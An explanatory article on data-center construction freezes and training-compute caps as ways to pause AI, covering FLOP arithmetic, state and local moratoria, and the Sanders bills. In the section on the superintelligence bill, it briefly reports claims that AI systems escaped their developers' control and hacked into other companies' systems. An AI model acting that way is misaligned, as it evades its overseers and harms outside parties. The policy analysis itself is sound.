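# Construction freezes and training-compute caps as ways to pause AI

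## The two measures and where they come from

Construction freezes and training-compute caps are two kinds of law that would pause advanced artificial intelligence by limiting the computation it uses. A construction freeze bars firms from building or enlarging data centers, the buildings full of networked computers that house AI systems. A training-compute cap bars developers from training any model with more than a set amount of computation. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, sponsored a federal bill of each kind in 2026, but Congress has passed neither.

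### From arithmetic to a model

A large AI model is a file of numbers called parameters. Developers start with random values, feed in text cut into short pieces called tokens, have the model predict each next token, and adjust the parameters after every batch to improve the predictions. This process is called a training run, and large runs go through trillions of tokens over weeks or months. Next, in post-training, developers train the same model further, using worked examples (fine-tuning) or rewards for good answers (reinforcement learning). Running the finished model to answer users or carry out tasks is called inference.

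A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. A standard estimate of that total is 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The factor is 6 because applying one parameter to one token takes a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more operations. Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Inference skips the adjustment, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 8 × 10^11 FLOP for each token this model processes. That is far less than the training run took, but inference is repeated for every user. Once a model has processed more than three times as many tokens as it was trained on, inference has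 used more computation than training did.

A chip's speed is measured separately, in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, can do about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and analysts state the size of a cluster in "H100-equivalents". Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so it is reasonable to assume they average 40 percent of top speed. At that rate, 10,000 H100s finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. Each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers, network gear and cooling, so the whole cluster needs some 14 megawatts (a megawatt, MW, is one million watts). Newer chips do more computation per watt, so the conversion between megawatts and FLOP keeps changing. Megawatts also measure the capacity of a site, which may be used for other work or left idle, whereas FLOP measure the size of a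 particular job.

Regulators like regulating computation partly because they can measure it before a model exists, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Computation also depends on things that are hard to hide, such as substations, cooling plants and halls of expensive chips. The chips depend on a small number of companies. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips in use, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the leading ones. A single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs, and three companies supply almost all of the high-bandwidth memory. Data and algorithms have no such chokepoint, since anyone who has them can copy them.

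A FLOP count is a stand-in for a model's capability and cannot measure danger directly. The same count represents more capability over time, because better methods get more out of the same computation (researchers call this algorithmic efficiency). *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, a KSL article from the 2024 debate over a California safety bill, quotes the physicist Anthony Aguirre calling the number "sort of the best thing we have". Aguirre directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and supported the bill, yet even he claimed no more for the number than that.

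### The two measures defined

A construction freeze is a legal ban, temporary or open-ended, on building or expanding data centers above some size or of some type. Enforcing one mostly involves permits, construction and power connections. The ban limits how many chips a country can house and power in the future, but it doesn't restrict how owners use the chips they already have. Sanders's version would cover sites that develop or run AI at scale, along with any site above 20 MW that has the dense server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

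A training-compute cap is a legal limit on the total computation that a developer may use to train one model. It restricts training rather than facilities, so under a cap of 10^25 FLOP a company could legally own a million chips as long as no single model took more than that to train. Inference does not count toward the limit, and whether post-training does depends on how the law is written. Caps are easy to confuse with the reporting thresholds in several existing laws, which are also measured in FLOP, but crossing a reporting threshold only requires the developer to file paperwork or run tests for the government, while exceeding a cap is illegal.

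### The freeze: from zoning hearings to Congress

The freeze began in local land-use politics. A data center developer usually needs a county or town to rezone land or grant a permit, and neighbors who dislike the noise, the water use or the prospect of higher electricity bills can object at the public hearing. A council that wants more time can adopt a moratorium, approving no applications for six months or a year while its staff rewrite the zoning code. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents turned out against a proposed project. By March 2026, more than 100 communities had moratoriums in force and 12 states had proposals for statewide ones, according to Sanders's Senate office in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Most of these fights were about land, water and power bills, and AI mattered mainly as the intended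 use of the buildings.

In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups, led by Food & Water Watch, wrote to Congress asking for a national moratorium on new data centers. They still mainly raised the same concerns as local opponents, but on a national scale, citing emissions, water and household electricity costs. Sanders took up the call the same month, and on March 25, 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a federal bill, S. 4214. By then the purpose had changed, and Sanders's Senate office presented the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" that would give democracy a chance to catch up.

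The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* opens with sixteen findings, in which Congress would state its reasons for the freeze. Only one concerns electricity. It cites a data center that Mark Zuckerberg is building in Louisiana, which will use three times as much electricity as the city of New Orleans. The other fifteen collect statements by or about executives and scientists on job losses, surveillance, human extinction and the need to slow down. The conditions for lifting the freeze cover power bills and pollution, along with federal safety review of AI products and protections for workers.

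Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on June 24, 2026, with nine cosponsors. Her House office's announcement, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), closely follows the March one, but Sanders's list of what unsafe AI products threaten ended with "the future of humanity", while hers ends with "long-term economic and social stability". The bill-tracking service LegiScan lists the two bills as the same in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), so the difference is in how the sponsors presented them. It hints at how mixed the freeze's supporters are, since people can want the same data center stopped because they fear for their electricity bills or because they fear for the human species.

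### The cap: from an open letter to Congress

The idea of caps came instead from researchers and campaigners who worry about AI systems that people cannot control. In March 2023, eight days after the AI company OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. If the labs would not stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". No leading lab announced a pause in response, and no government imposed one.

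The letter also contained no measure of "powerful", so later drafters have had to supply one. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation training GPT-4 took. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, later estimated it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Governments began using FLOP in rules soon afterwards, but only to decide who had to report information or run tests. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and owners to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress also used the 10^20 figure to define a "covered data center", so drafters can state the size of a site in computing capacity as well as in megawatts. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than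 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents.

In September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would require the Secretary of Energy to set up a federal evaluation program for advanced AI. According to Legisletter's summary, developers who start a training run above 10^26 operations would have to take part.

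None of these rules made a training run illegal because of its size, and the proposals to do so came from outside government. In October 2025 Bengio, fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and many others signed a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A month later researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, published a draft international agreement under which the United States, China and other signatories would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor the chips that could carry them out.

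Sanders combined the prohibition and the cap in one bill, which he announced on September 3, 2026 with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The sponsors argued mainly from that summer's events. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's Senate office said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases of their AI systems escaping control and hacking into other companies' systems. The office also held the three companies to their own promises, including Anthropic's 2023 pledge to "pause the scaling" of models that advanced faster than its safeguards.

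The two lawmakers introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House) on September 23. The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, which the sponsors define by what a system can do rather than how much computation went into it. It would also pause "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules in place. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the official section-by-section summary defines advanced systems as those trained on 10^25 or more operations. That is about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so the threshold is close to the model that the letter's signatories picked three and a half years earlier. Less powerful systems would be exempt from the pause, and Casar stressed in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’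 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) that the bill would not pause all AI.

### One senator, two bills

The findings of S. 4214, Sanders's Senate bill to freeze construction, quote at length from the 2023 letter that first proposed the training cap, including its sentence about a government moratorium. They also quote the 2025 statement on superintelligence. The letter is a slightly odd fit for the bill, because its signatories wanted labs to stop training, while S. 4214 would stop construction. A lab with enough chips already running could begin a larger training run than GPT-4's on the day the bill took effect. The September bill is much closer to what the signatories wanted, and Axios accordingly described its pause as a "renewed demand" by Sanders.

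Neither bill is known to have left committee. The U.S. Senate sent S. 4214 to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day it was introduced, and LegiScan lists no action after that. According to LegiScan, the House version went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and to the Foreign Affairs Committee, the latter probably because the bill would ban exporting AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. The superintelligence bill also "remains in committee", according to the Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

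Democrats retook both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the result as at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Casar and Sanders had said that their bill should be a top priority if the party retook both chambers, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. But bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the present one ends on January 3, 2027. Unless both chambers act before then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills.

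A Senate majority of 56 is also short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, and neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Speaking about what he now calls super intelligence, President Trump told the United Nations in September, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." It is not clear that the new majority wants a pause. The November AI proposals that Lau and colleagues describe include incident reporting, audits and tighter controls on chip exports, and they call the shape of the coming effort "as yet unclear".

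Any sponsor who tries again in 2027 will have to decide whether to press for the freeze, the cap or both, and six tests bear on that choice. Targeting is how much dangerous activity a measure stops, and how much harmless activity it stops too. Thresholds matter because a firm can build or train just below any legal limit. Verification is whether inspectors can tell a compliant firm from a cheating one. A pause also needs a condition for ending it and somebody with the power to declare that condition met. Support is who would vote for each measure and why. Durability is how long the law would remain binding as chips and training methods improve and governments change.

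## What a construction freeze stops and what it leaves running

A construction freeze does not restrict existing chips, so how well it targets dangerous AI depends on how much of the danger would come from data centers not yet built.

### From an empty field to a working cluster

A developer starts by securing land and asking the county or town to zone it for a data center. The state environmental agency reviews the permits the site needs, typically for wetlands, stormwater runoff during construction, and air pollution from backup generators or on-site gas turbines. Meanwhile, the developer applies for a grid connection, and engineers study whether the existing lines can carry the extra load. Crews put up the building, the substation and the cooling plant. The chips go in near the end because they are the most expensive part and lose value quickly. Once the grid operator allows the site to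 switch on its power, the owner can train models or serve users.

The steps overlap, but together they can take years. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the state's main grid, groups connection requests of 75 MW or more into a single study called Batch Zero. When regulators approved the process in June 2026, ERCOT expected to publish a transmission plan for the group in fall 2027, and most applicants expected to be operating by 2030, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026). A zoning freeze therefore mostly removes computing power that would have arrived years later, while refusing to supply power idles buildings that are nearly ready.

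| Step | Who decides | Freeze that acts at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Land and zoning | County, city or town | Local moratoria |
| Environmental permits | State agency | New York's order; the Texas permit pause, which ended in November 2026 |
| Grid connection and energizing | Grid operator and utility | The Texas grid pause |
| Construction | Developer | S. 4214, if Congress passes it |
| Chip installation | Owner | S. 4214, depending on what "upgrading" means |
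| Operation | Owner | None |

Construction also matters more to AI developers than it used to. They once rented small amounts of computation, but by the 2020s they were buying tens of thousands of chips. To grow further, they now need large new data centers, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains. A freeze ten years ago would hardly have affected AI research, whereas one today would affect the leading companies, though only once they outgrow their existing computing capacity.

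### Local moratoria

Local freezes are the most common kind. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Denver is a fairly typical case. Its council voted in May to halt data center construction for a year, according to CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* Oakley, California, imposed a temporary ban while officials draft zoning rules and study environmental effects. Some towns' freezes cover more than AI data centers. Perth, in upstate New York, passed a one-year halt on data centers of any kind, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud*.

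A local moratorium does not apply in the next county, so a developer can try to build there. Developers who applied before the moratorium began can also challenge it. The developer of a proposed $3.6 billion data center is suing the village of Lordstown, Ohio, claiming that the village adopted a ban and later a moratorium after the company had filed its plan under the existing zoning rules.

Delay could also push some projects abroad. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American site more than $500 million over its life. However, S. 4214's export ban would restrict where developers could take their chips.

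### New York: state environmental permits

Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* counts at least 15 states that have considered pausing data center construction. New York became the first to impose a pause on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62. The order delays projects of 50 MW or more for up to a year, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026), but it sets no deadline for the environmental study that would end the delay.

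Under the order, the state's Department of Environmental Conservation must stop processing discretionary permits for building or expanding such sites. Officials can refuse a discretionary permit on its merits, whereas they must issue other permits once the paperwork is in order. The order could affect a large amount of planned capacity. In May 2026, nearly 12 gigawatts of data center projects were waiting to connect to New York's grid, and more than 8 gigawatts had joined the queue in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

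A developer can still legally build a very large data center in New York during the pause. A project that needs only local zoning and building permits may be able to go ahead, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). A project whose state application was already complete on July 14 can also go ahead. The order also exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, including Empire AI, the state's academic computing consortium.

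Smaller projects fall outside the statewide freeze. The company DataBank wants to add 15 MW to a site in Orangetown, north of New York City. Its lawyer told the Rockland County Business Journal that the site would stay under 50 MW even after the expansion. The town's planning board still slowed the project through an ordinary local procedure, by voting for a deeper environmental review.

The state legislature had already passed a stricter moratorium, A11560, in June. It defines data centers as facilities of at least 1 MW and imposes heavier duties at 5 and 20 MW. The bill would exempt any project that had started construction by its effective date, but the governor's order has no such exemption. A half-built site that still needed a state permit could therefore continue under the bill but be halted under the order. Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill by November 23 and has until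 the end of the year to decide, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

### Texas: the grid and the permits

Texas has had two pauses. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to audit all data centers seeking to connect to the ERCOT grid and to finish "before any data center project moves forward" (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). The same day, ERCOT stopped work on Batch Zero and stopped approving requests to energize data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

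The pause mostly applies to about 300 large projects, which have to prove they are ready to build, for example by producing a lease or a deed. Texas Standard's *Gov. Abbott has ordered a pause on data center approvals* notes that ERCOT had already planned to check this, but at the same time as its grid study. Much of the delay comes from doing the check and the study one after the other.

KERA News' *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) lists several kinds of project that escape the freeze: sites under construction with an approved connection, sites that generate their own power and don't need the grid, and sites in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's territory. It isn't clear how far the exemption for approved sites goes. Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* reports that ERCOT will not let large computing sites energize until it has verified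 them, and it mentions no exception for those with an approved connection. An owner with an approved connection and a finished building could therefore still have to wait for power.

The second pause began on September 21, when Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to stop approving air and stormwater permits for data centers. HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and the FracTracker Alliance, noticed in October that some construction permits were still going through. The commission said it had suspended those permits. It then shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications. By November 16 it was issuing permits again.

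For about eight weeks, each pause closed a loophole in the other. A developer could avoid the grid pause by burning gas on site, but gas turbines generally need an air permit. Now that the commission is issuing those permits again, generating power on site is the clearest way around the grid pause. As of November 28, the grid pause had no announced end.

The headline totals exaggerate how much computing capacity Texas has held back. In August, ERCOT's queue contained requests for more than 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of them from data centers, on a grid whose record demand is a little over 90 gigawatts. Developers were never likely to build most of that, and pausing a request for a data center that would not have been built has no effect on AI. When ERCOT sorted the projects in September, it excluded 373, totaling 302 gigawatts, from Batch Zero and conditionally placed 204, totaling 66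 gigawatts, in the top tier.

### Faster chips in the same building

Neither state's freeze ordinarily stops an owner from replacing old chips with faster ones in a working data center. Swapping servers inside an existing building usually requires no new environmental permit, and if the site draws no more power than before, it needs no larger grid connection.

Replacing a site's chips can add a lot of computing capacity. A 280 MW site can run 200,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts per chip. If its owner replaced them with chips that did twice as much computation per watt, the site would have the capacity of 400,000 H100s without drawing more power. A freeze that counts only buildings and power would miss this increase.

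Under S. 4214, a U.S. Senate bill, the "construction or upgrading" of AI data centers could not "commence or proceed" until Congress had passed the required laws. "Proceed" means crews would have to stop work on half-finished sites, which many moratoria leave alone. "Upgrading" would extend the freeze to data centers already running, but the bill does not define the word.

Its definition of a data center includes equipment and "server racks" as well as buildings, so replacing a hall full of old racks with faster ones would probably count as upgrading the data center. Replacing a broken chip with an identical one looks more like repair. Other cases are harder to classify, such as replacing a broken H100 with a newer chip because the old model is no longer on sale, installing faster networking so that the existing chips spend less time idle, or filling an empty hall in a finished building.

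Regulators would constantly face the question of whether replacing a chip counts as maintenance or an upgrade. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 H100s, Meta counted 148 interruptions caused by faulty chips. If regulators allowed only identical replacements, existing capacity would stay level at best and would shrink as older chips became hard to buy. If they treated any chip swap as maintenance, capacity would keep rising with each new generation of chips. Even then, physical limits would restrain some owners, because the newest racks can draw more than 100 kilowatts each and need liquid cooling. An older air-cooled hall would first need new pipes and power equipment, and it is hard to see how that work could count as maintenance.

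### What existing chips can still do

Even the strictest reading of "upgrading" would leave room for a very large training run. Suppose a company has 200,000 H100-equivalents that currently answer users' questions and run small experiments, and it puts all of them on one training run for 100 days. At 40 percent of top speed, the total is

200,000 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 7 × 10^26 FLOP.

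As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of training compute for any model was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. The hypothetical company could exceed that in a little over three months without building anything, and neither S. 4214 nor the state and local freezes would prohibit the run. The calculation assumes that the chips are close enough together, or have fast enough links, to work on a single model.

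The biggest companies could assemble a cluster of that size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the example uses roughly one percent of them. Ownership of the largest sites is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks 86 sites that together hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity.

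Koopmanschap and Barten divide the control of AI hardware into three jobs: tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure that known chips aren't used for anything forbidden. A construction freeze does part of the first job by limiting where new chips can go, but does nothing about the other two. A company could also keep improving its current models through post-training, or give them better software tools, without a new building.

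The freezes also affect a lot of computing that has little to do with advanced AI. New York's order covers any sufficiently large site that stores or processes data, so it could delay a data center for video streaming or bank records. The Texas pause includes cryptocurrency mines. That breadth makes sense for a town worried about noise or water, because a bank's servers need cooling too. But it is poorly targeted for stopping dangerous AI, because the state could delay the bank's servers while the 100-day training run went ahead in an existing building next door.

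The strongest argument for a freeze is that data centers are growing quickly. The power capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. If growth would otherwise continue at that rate, a 20-month national freeze that stopped work in progress would leave the largest American site with about a quarter of the power it would have had. Companies could partly compensate by training for longer or linking several sites, but a developer that planned to use ten times as much computation would eventually run out of chips to reassign. A freeze is therefore much better at preventing large training runs a few years from now than one next month.

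### Who goes short

If capacity stopped growing while demand kept rising, chip owners would decide who went without. Companies rarely publish how they divide their computing power, but a few earlier shortages give some idea. In January 2026, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors that the company was giving scarce chips first to its own products, such as Copilot, and then to its own research and development. Azure cloud customers got the remainder. In March 2025, OpenAI temporarily limited how many images people could make after a new image generator in ChatGPT proved more popular than expected.

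Safety researchers have lost out too. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported the following year that the team never received anything close to that.

None of those shortages came from a legal freeze, so they are weak evidence about what one would do. They do suggest that a freeze would affect outside customers and researchers without a product to ship before it affected the team training the next flagship model. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of models it released. A company in that position could protect its next big run by cutting experiments, at least for a while. But researchers find better training methods through experiments, so a freeze might slow AI progress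 more by reducing experiments than by preventing any particular run.

Paying users have some protection because their money helps fund the training. A laboratory that took most of its chips away from them for 100 days would lose revenue and probably customers. It would be most tempted to do so if it thought a rival was about to do the same. Companies that already own large sites would be best placed to make this choice, while newcomers would have to rent from them at prices raised by the shortage.

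## What a training-compute cap stops and what it leaves running

A training-compute cap would outlaw the 100-day training run that a construction freeze leaves legal. The company could keep its 200,000 chips, buy more and use them all to answer users' questions. How much a cap stops depends on which computation the law counts, because a developer who can leave some of it out of the total can train a more capable model than the limit is meant to allow.

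### Two ways to count a run

An inspector can work out how much compute a training run used from the model or from the chips. The model-based formula is 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest Llama 3.1 model. The chip-based formula multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the time they ran.

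Meta reported that the same model took 30.84 million hours of H100 time, or about 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. At 40 percent of top speed, the total is

1.11 × 10^11 seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The chip-based estimate is about 17 percent higher than the model-based one. The two would match if the chips had averaged 34 percent of their top speed, and some of the gap may be work the chips repeated after crashes. Under a limit of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the run would be legal by the model-based formula but illegal by the chip-based one, so a cap has to specify which formula counts.

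Both formulas can also give badly wrong totals for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many recent ones do. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the correct total is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An inspector who counted all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the model was far above a limit of 10^25.

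To use the chip-based formula, an inspector has to know what numerical precision the chips used. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so an inspector who assumed 16-bit training could miss about half the operations if the training was 8-bit. The inspector also needs trustworthy records of how long the chips ran, which might come from attestation, a signed statement from the hardware or its owner.

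The model-based formula has a big advantage for a law with criminal penalties because developers can work out whether a planned run would be legal before they start it, from the number of parameters and tokens they choose.

### What goes into the total

Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, has usually accounted for most of the training compute. Developers now do a good deal of work outside that phase, and a cap that ignored it would be easy to get around. The European Union's AI Act has a fairly broad rule that counts pretraining, fine-tuning and the production of artificial training text toward its threshold. Under a cap, developers would have much more reason to argue over each item, because the total would decide whether a model could legally exist.

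The computation used in reinforcement learning is hard to count because the model writes much of its own training material. The developer sets a problem, the model writes several attempts, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Writing an attempt takes the same computation as ordinary inference. If a 405-billion-parameter model writes 16 attempts at each of a million problems, averaging 10,000 tokens per attempt, the writing takes about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Training on only the best tenth of the attempts then takes about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. If a law treated the writing as inference, more than three quarters of the computation would not count toward the cap.

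Synthetic data, meaning training text written by an AI model, raises a similar problem. If the 405-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens for a smaller model to learn from, the writing takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on that text takes only about 5 × 10^22. Counting the writing seems reasonable when the developer produced or ordered the text for training. But nobody can trace all the chatbot text already on the web, so the rule would probably have to exclude it.

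Fine-tuning creates a loophole if the law counts each run separately. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10^24, declare it finished, and then start a "new" run from it with another 9 × 10^24. Counting all the compute used on a model since its random starting values would close the loophole, but a hospital that downloaded the largest Llama 3.1 model and fine-tuned it on medical notes would then be over the limit before it began.

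The European Commission's 2025 guidelines address a milder version of this problem. A company that modifies someone else's model counts as the developer of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A similar rule in a cap would spare the hospital, but drafters would have to stop developers from repeatedly adding just under a third.

Developers can also combine models. Engineers sometimes average the parameters of several models developed from the same original, which takes almost no computation but can combine what each model learned. A fair total would count the original's training once and add the later training of each model. A developer could instead keep ten models separate and write software that sends each question to the best one for it. If training each model took just under the limit of 10^25 FLOP, the whole product would have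 taken nearly ten times the limit, and its legality would depend on whether the law caps each model or the whole system.

Distillation, training one model on the answers of a better one, may be the hardest case for a cap. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model, to fine-tune several smaller models, which made them much better at mathematics. The fine-tuning took a tiny fraction of the computation that had gone into R1. If a cap left today's largest models in use, developers could keep using them as teachers for models below the limit. Counting all of the teacher's training compute toward the smaller model's total would prevent this, but it would also outlaw a small model whose training data included a few hundred chatbot answers.

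A failed training run adds nothing to any later model if the developer never uses its parameters again. But a developer could call a run a failure and quietly resume it a month later, so the exemption for failed runs should apply only while the parameters stay unused.

Experiments teach researchers how to train the next model better, even though they leave no parameters in the final model. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP per model, a company with 200,000 H100s could legally do about 70 separate runs just below the cap in the 100 days it would otherwise have spent on one giant run. So a cap directly stops the largest models but still allows much of the research that improves smaller ones.

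### The proposed limits

Proposed caps on a whole training run differ by a factor of a thousand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes the lowest, 10^24 FLOP. It would also cap post-training at 10^23 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

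Koopmanschap and Barten compare this draft with other proposals for international agreements. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a limit of 10^25 FLOP. Andrea Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute each propose 10^27. Such proposals also limit the speed of a computing cluster to 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP per second.

The times and costs below assume that chips average 40 percent of top speed and rent for $2 an hour.

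| Limit | Who proposes it | Time to reach it on 10,000 H100s | Rough cost of a run that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP, post-training only | Scher and colleagues | 7 hours | $140,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 3 days | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues; the Sanders and Casar bill, during its pause | 29 days | $14 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 8 years | $1.4 billion |

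A cluster of 10,000 H100s has a top speed of 10^19 FLOP per second, so the table also gives the shortest time anyone could take to reach each total under the lower speed limit. Under the higher limit, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about nine and a half months. A speed limit gives inspectors longer to notice a forbidden run, but it can't prevent one by itself. It would also restrict large clusters that only serve users, unless the law exempted them.

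The gap between 10^24 and 10^27 mostly comes from different views of how much risk to accept. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous, unlike setting it too low. They also expect better methods to make a 10^24 model more capable by the time an agreement takes effect. They want to stop AI progress before systems can automate AI research, and to keep it stopped for decades if necessary.

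Such a cautious limit would make it illegal for companies to train new models with as much compute as some that anyone can already download. The draft's examples of models just above the limit are DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using both under the agreement. The limit would also block some scientific work. Evo 2, a model the nonprofit Arc Institute trained on DNA sequences, took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training it would be illegal under the 10^24 limit and legal under the others, although a model that can design genomes may carry risks of its own.

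A cap of 10^27 would have had no immediate effect when these proposals came out. The highest published estimate for any model in September 2025 was half that amount, so the leading companies could have doubled their largest runs before reaching the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten find that Miotti's group and Aguirre would also license developers and require official approval before training, so regulators could block a worrying run well below the cap. Al Ramiah's group proposes neither measure, which may partly explain its lower cap, though it does propose limits on chip production.

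Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a lower compute threshold costs more to enforce because more people are able to break it. Thousands of companies and universities could afford a training run that costs $1.4 million, whereas few could afford one that costs $1.4 billion. Scher and colleagues would therefore bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

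The same group would also restrict research on better training methods, because a cap does not cover it. This restriction would apply to the 70 small experiments, which a cap allows. It would be much more intrusive than counting FLOP, since a new method can begin as an idea in a researcher's notebook.

### What the Sanders and Casar bill would forbid

According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill's pause would apply at 10^25 or more integer or floating-point operations, a threshold that the secretary of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, and developers could not deploy any they had not already released. Stan reports that the pause would start immediately.

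The ban on modifying a system extends the cap beyond new training runs. GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3.1 model are both above 10^25 FLOP by the estimates given earlier, so even a small amount of further training on either would be illegal. This keeps developers from evading the cap by splitting one large run into several smaller ones. It would also stop the hospital from fine-tuning its copy of Llama, unless the department made an exception.

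The loss of safety repairs would be more serious. Companies often retrain a released model after users find a way to make it give dangerous instructions. Under a strict reading of the clause, a company could not do this for a covered model until the pause ended. It might still be able to add a separate filter that blocks the dangerous requests. The department or a court would also have to settle whether new written instructions or software tools count as "modifying" the system.

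People could mostly keep using the chatbots already on the market. According to The Standard, the deployment ban applies only to unreleased systems, and Tom's Guide likewise concludes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot.

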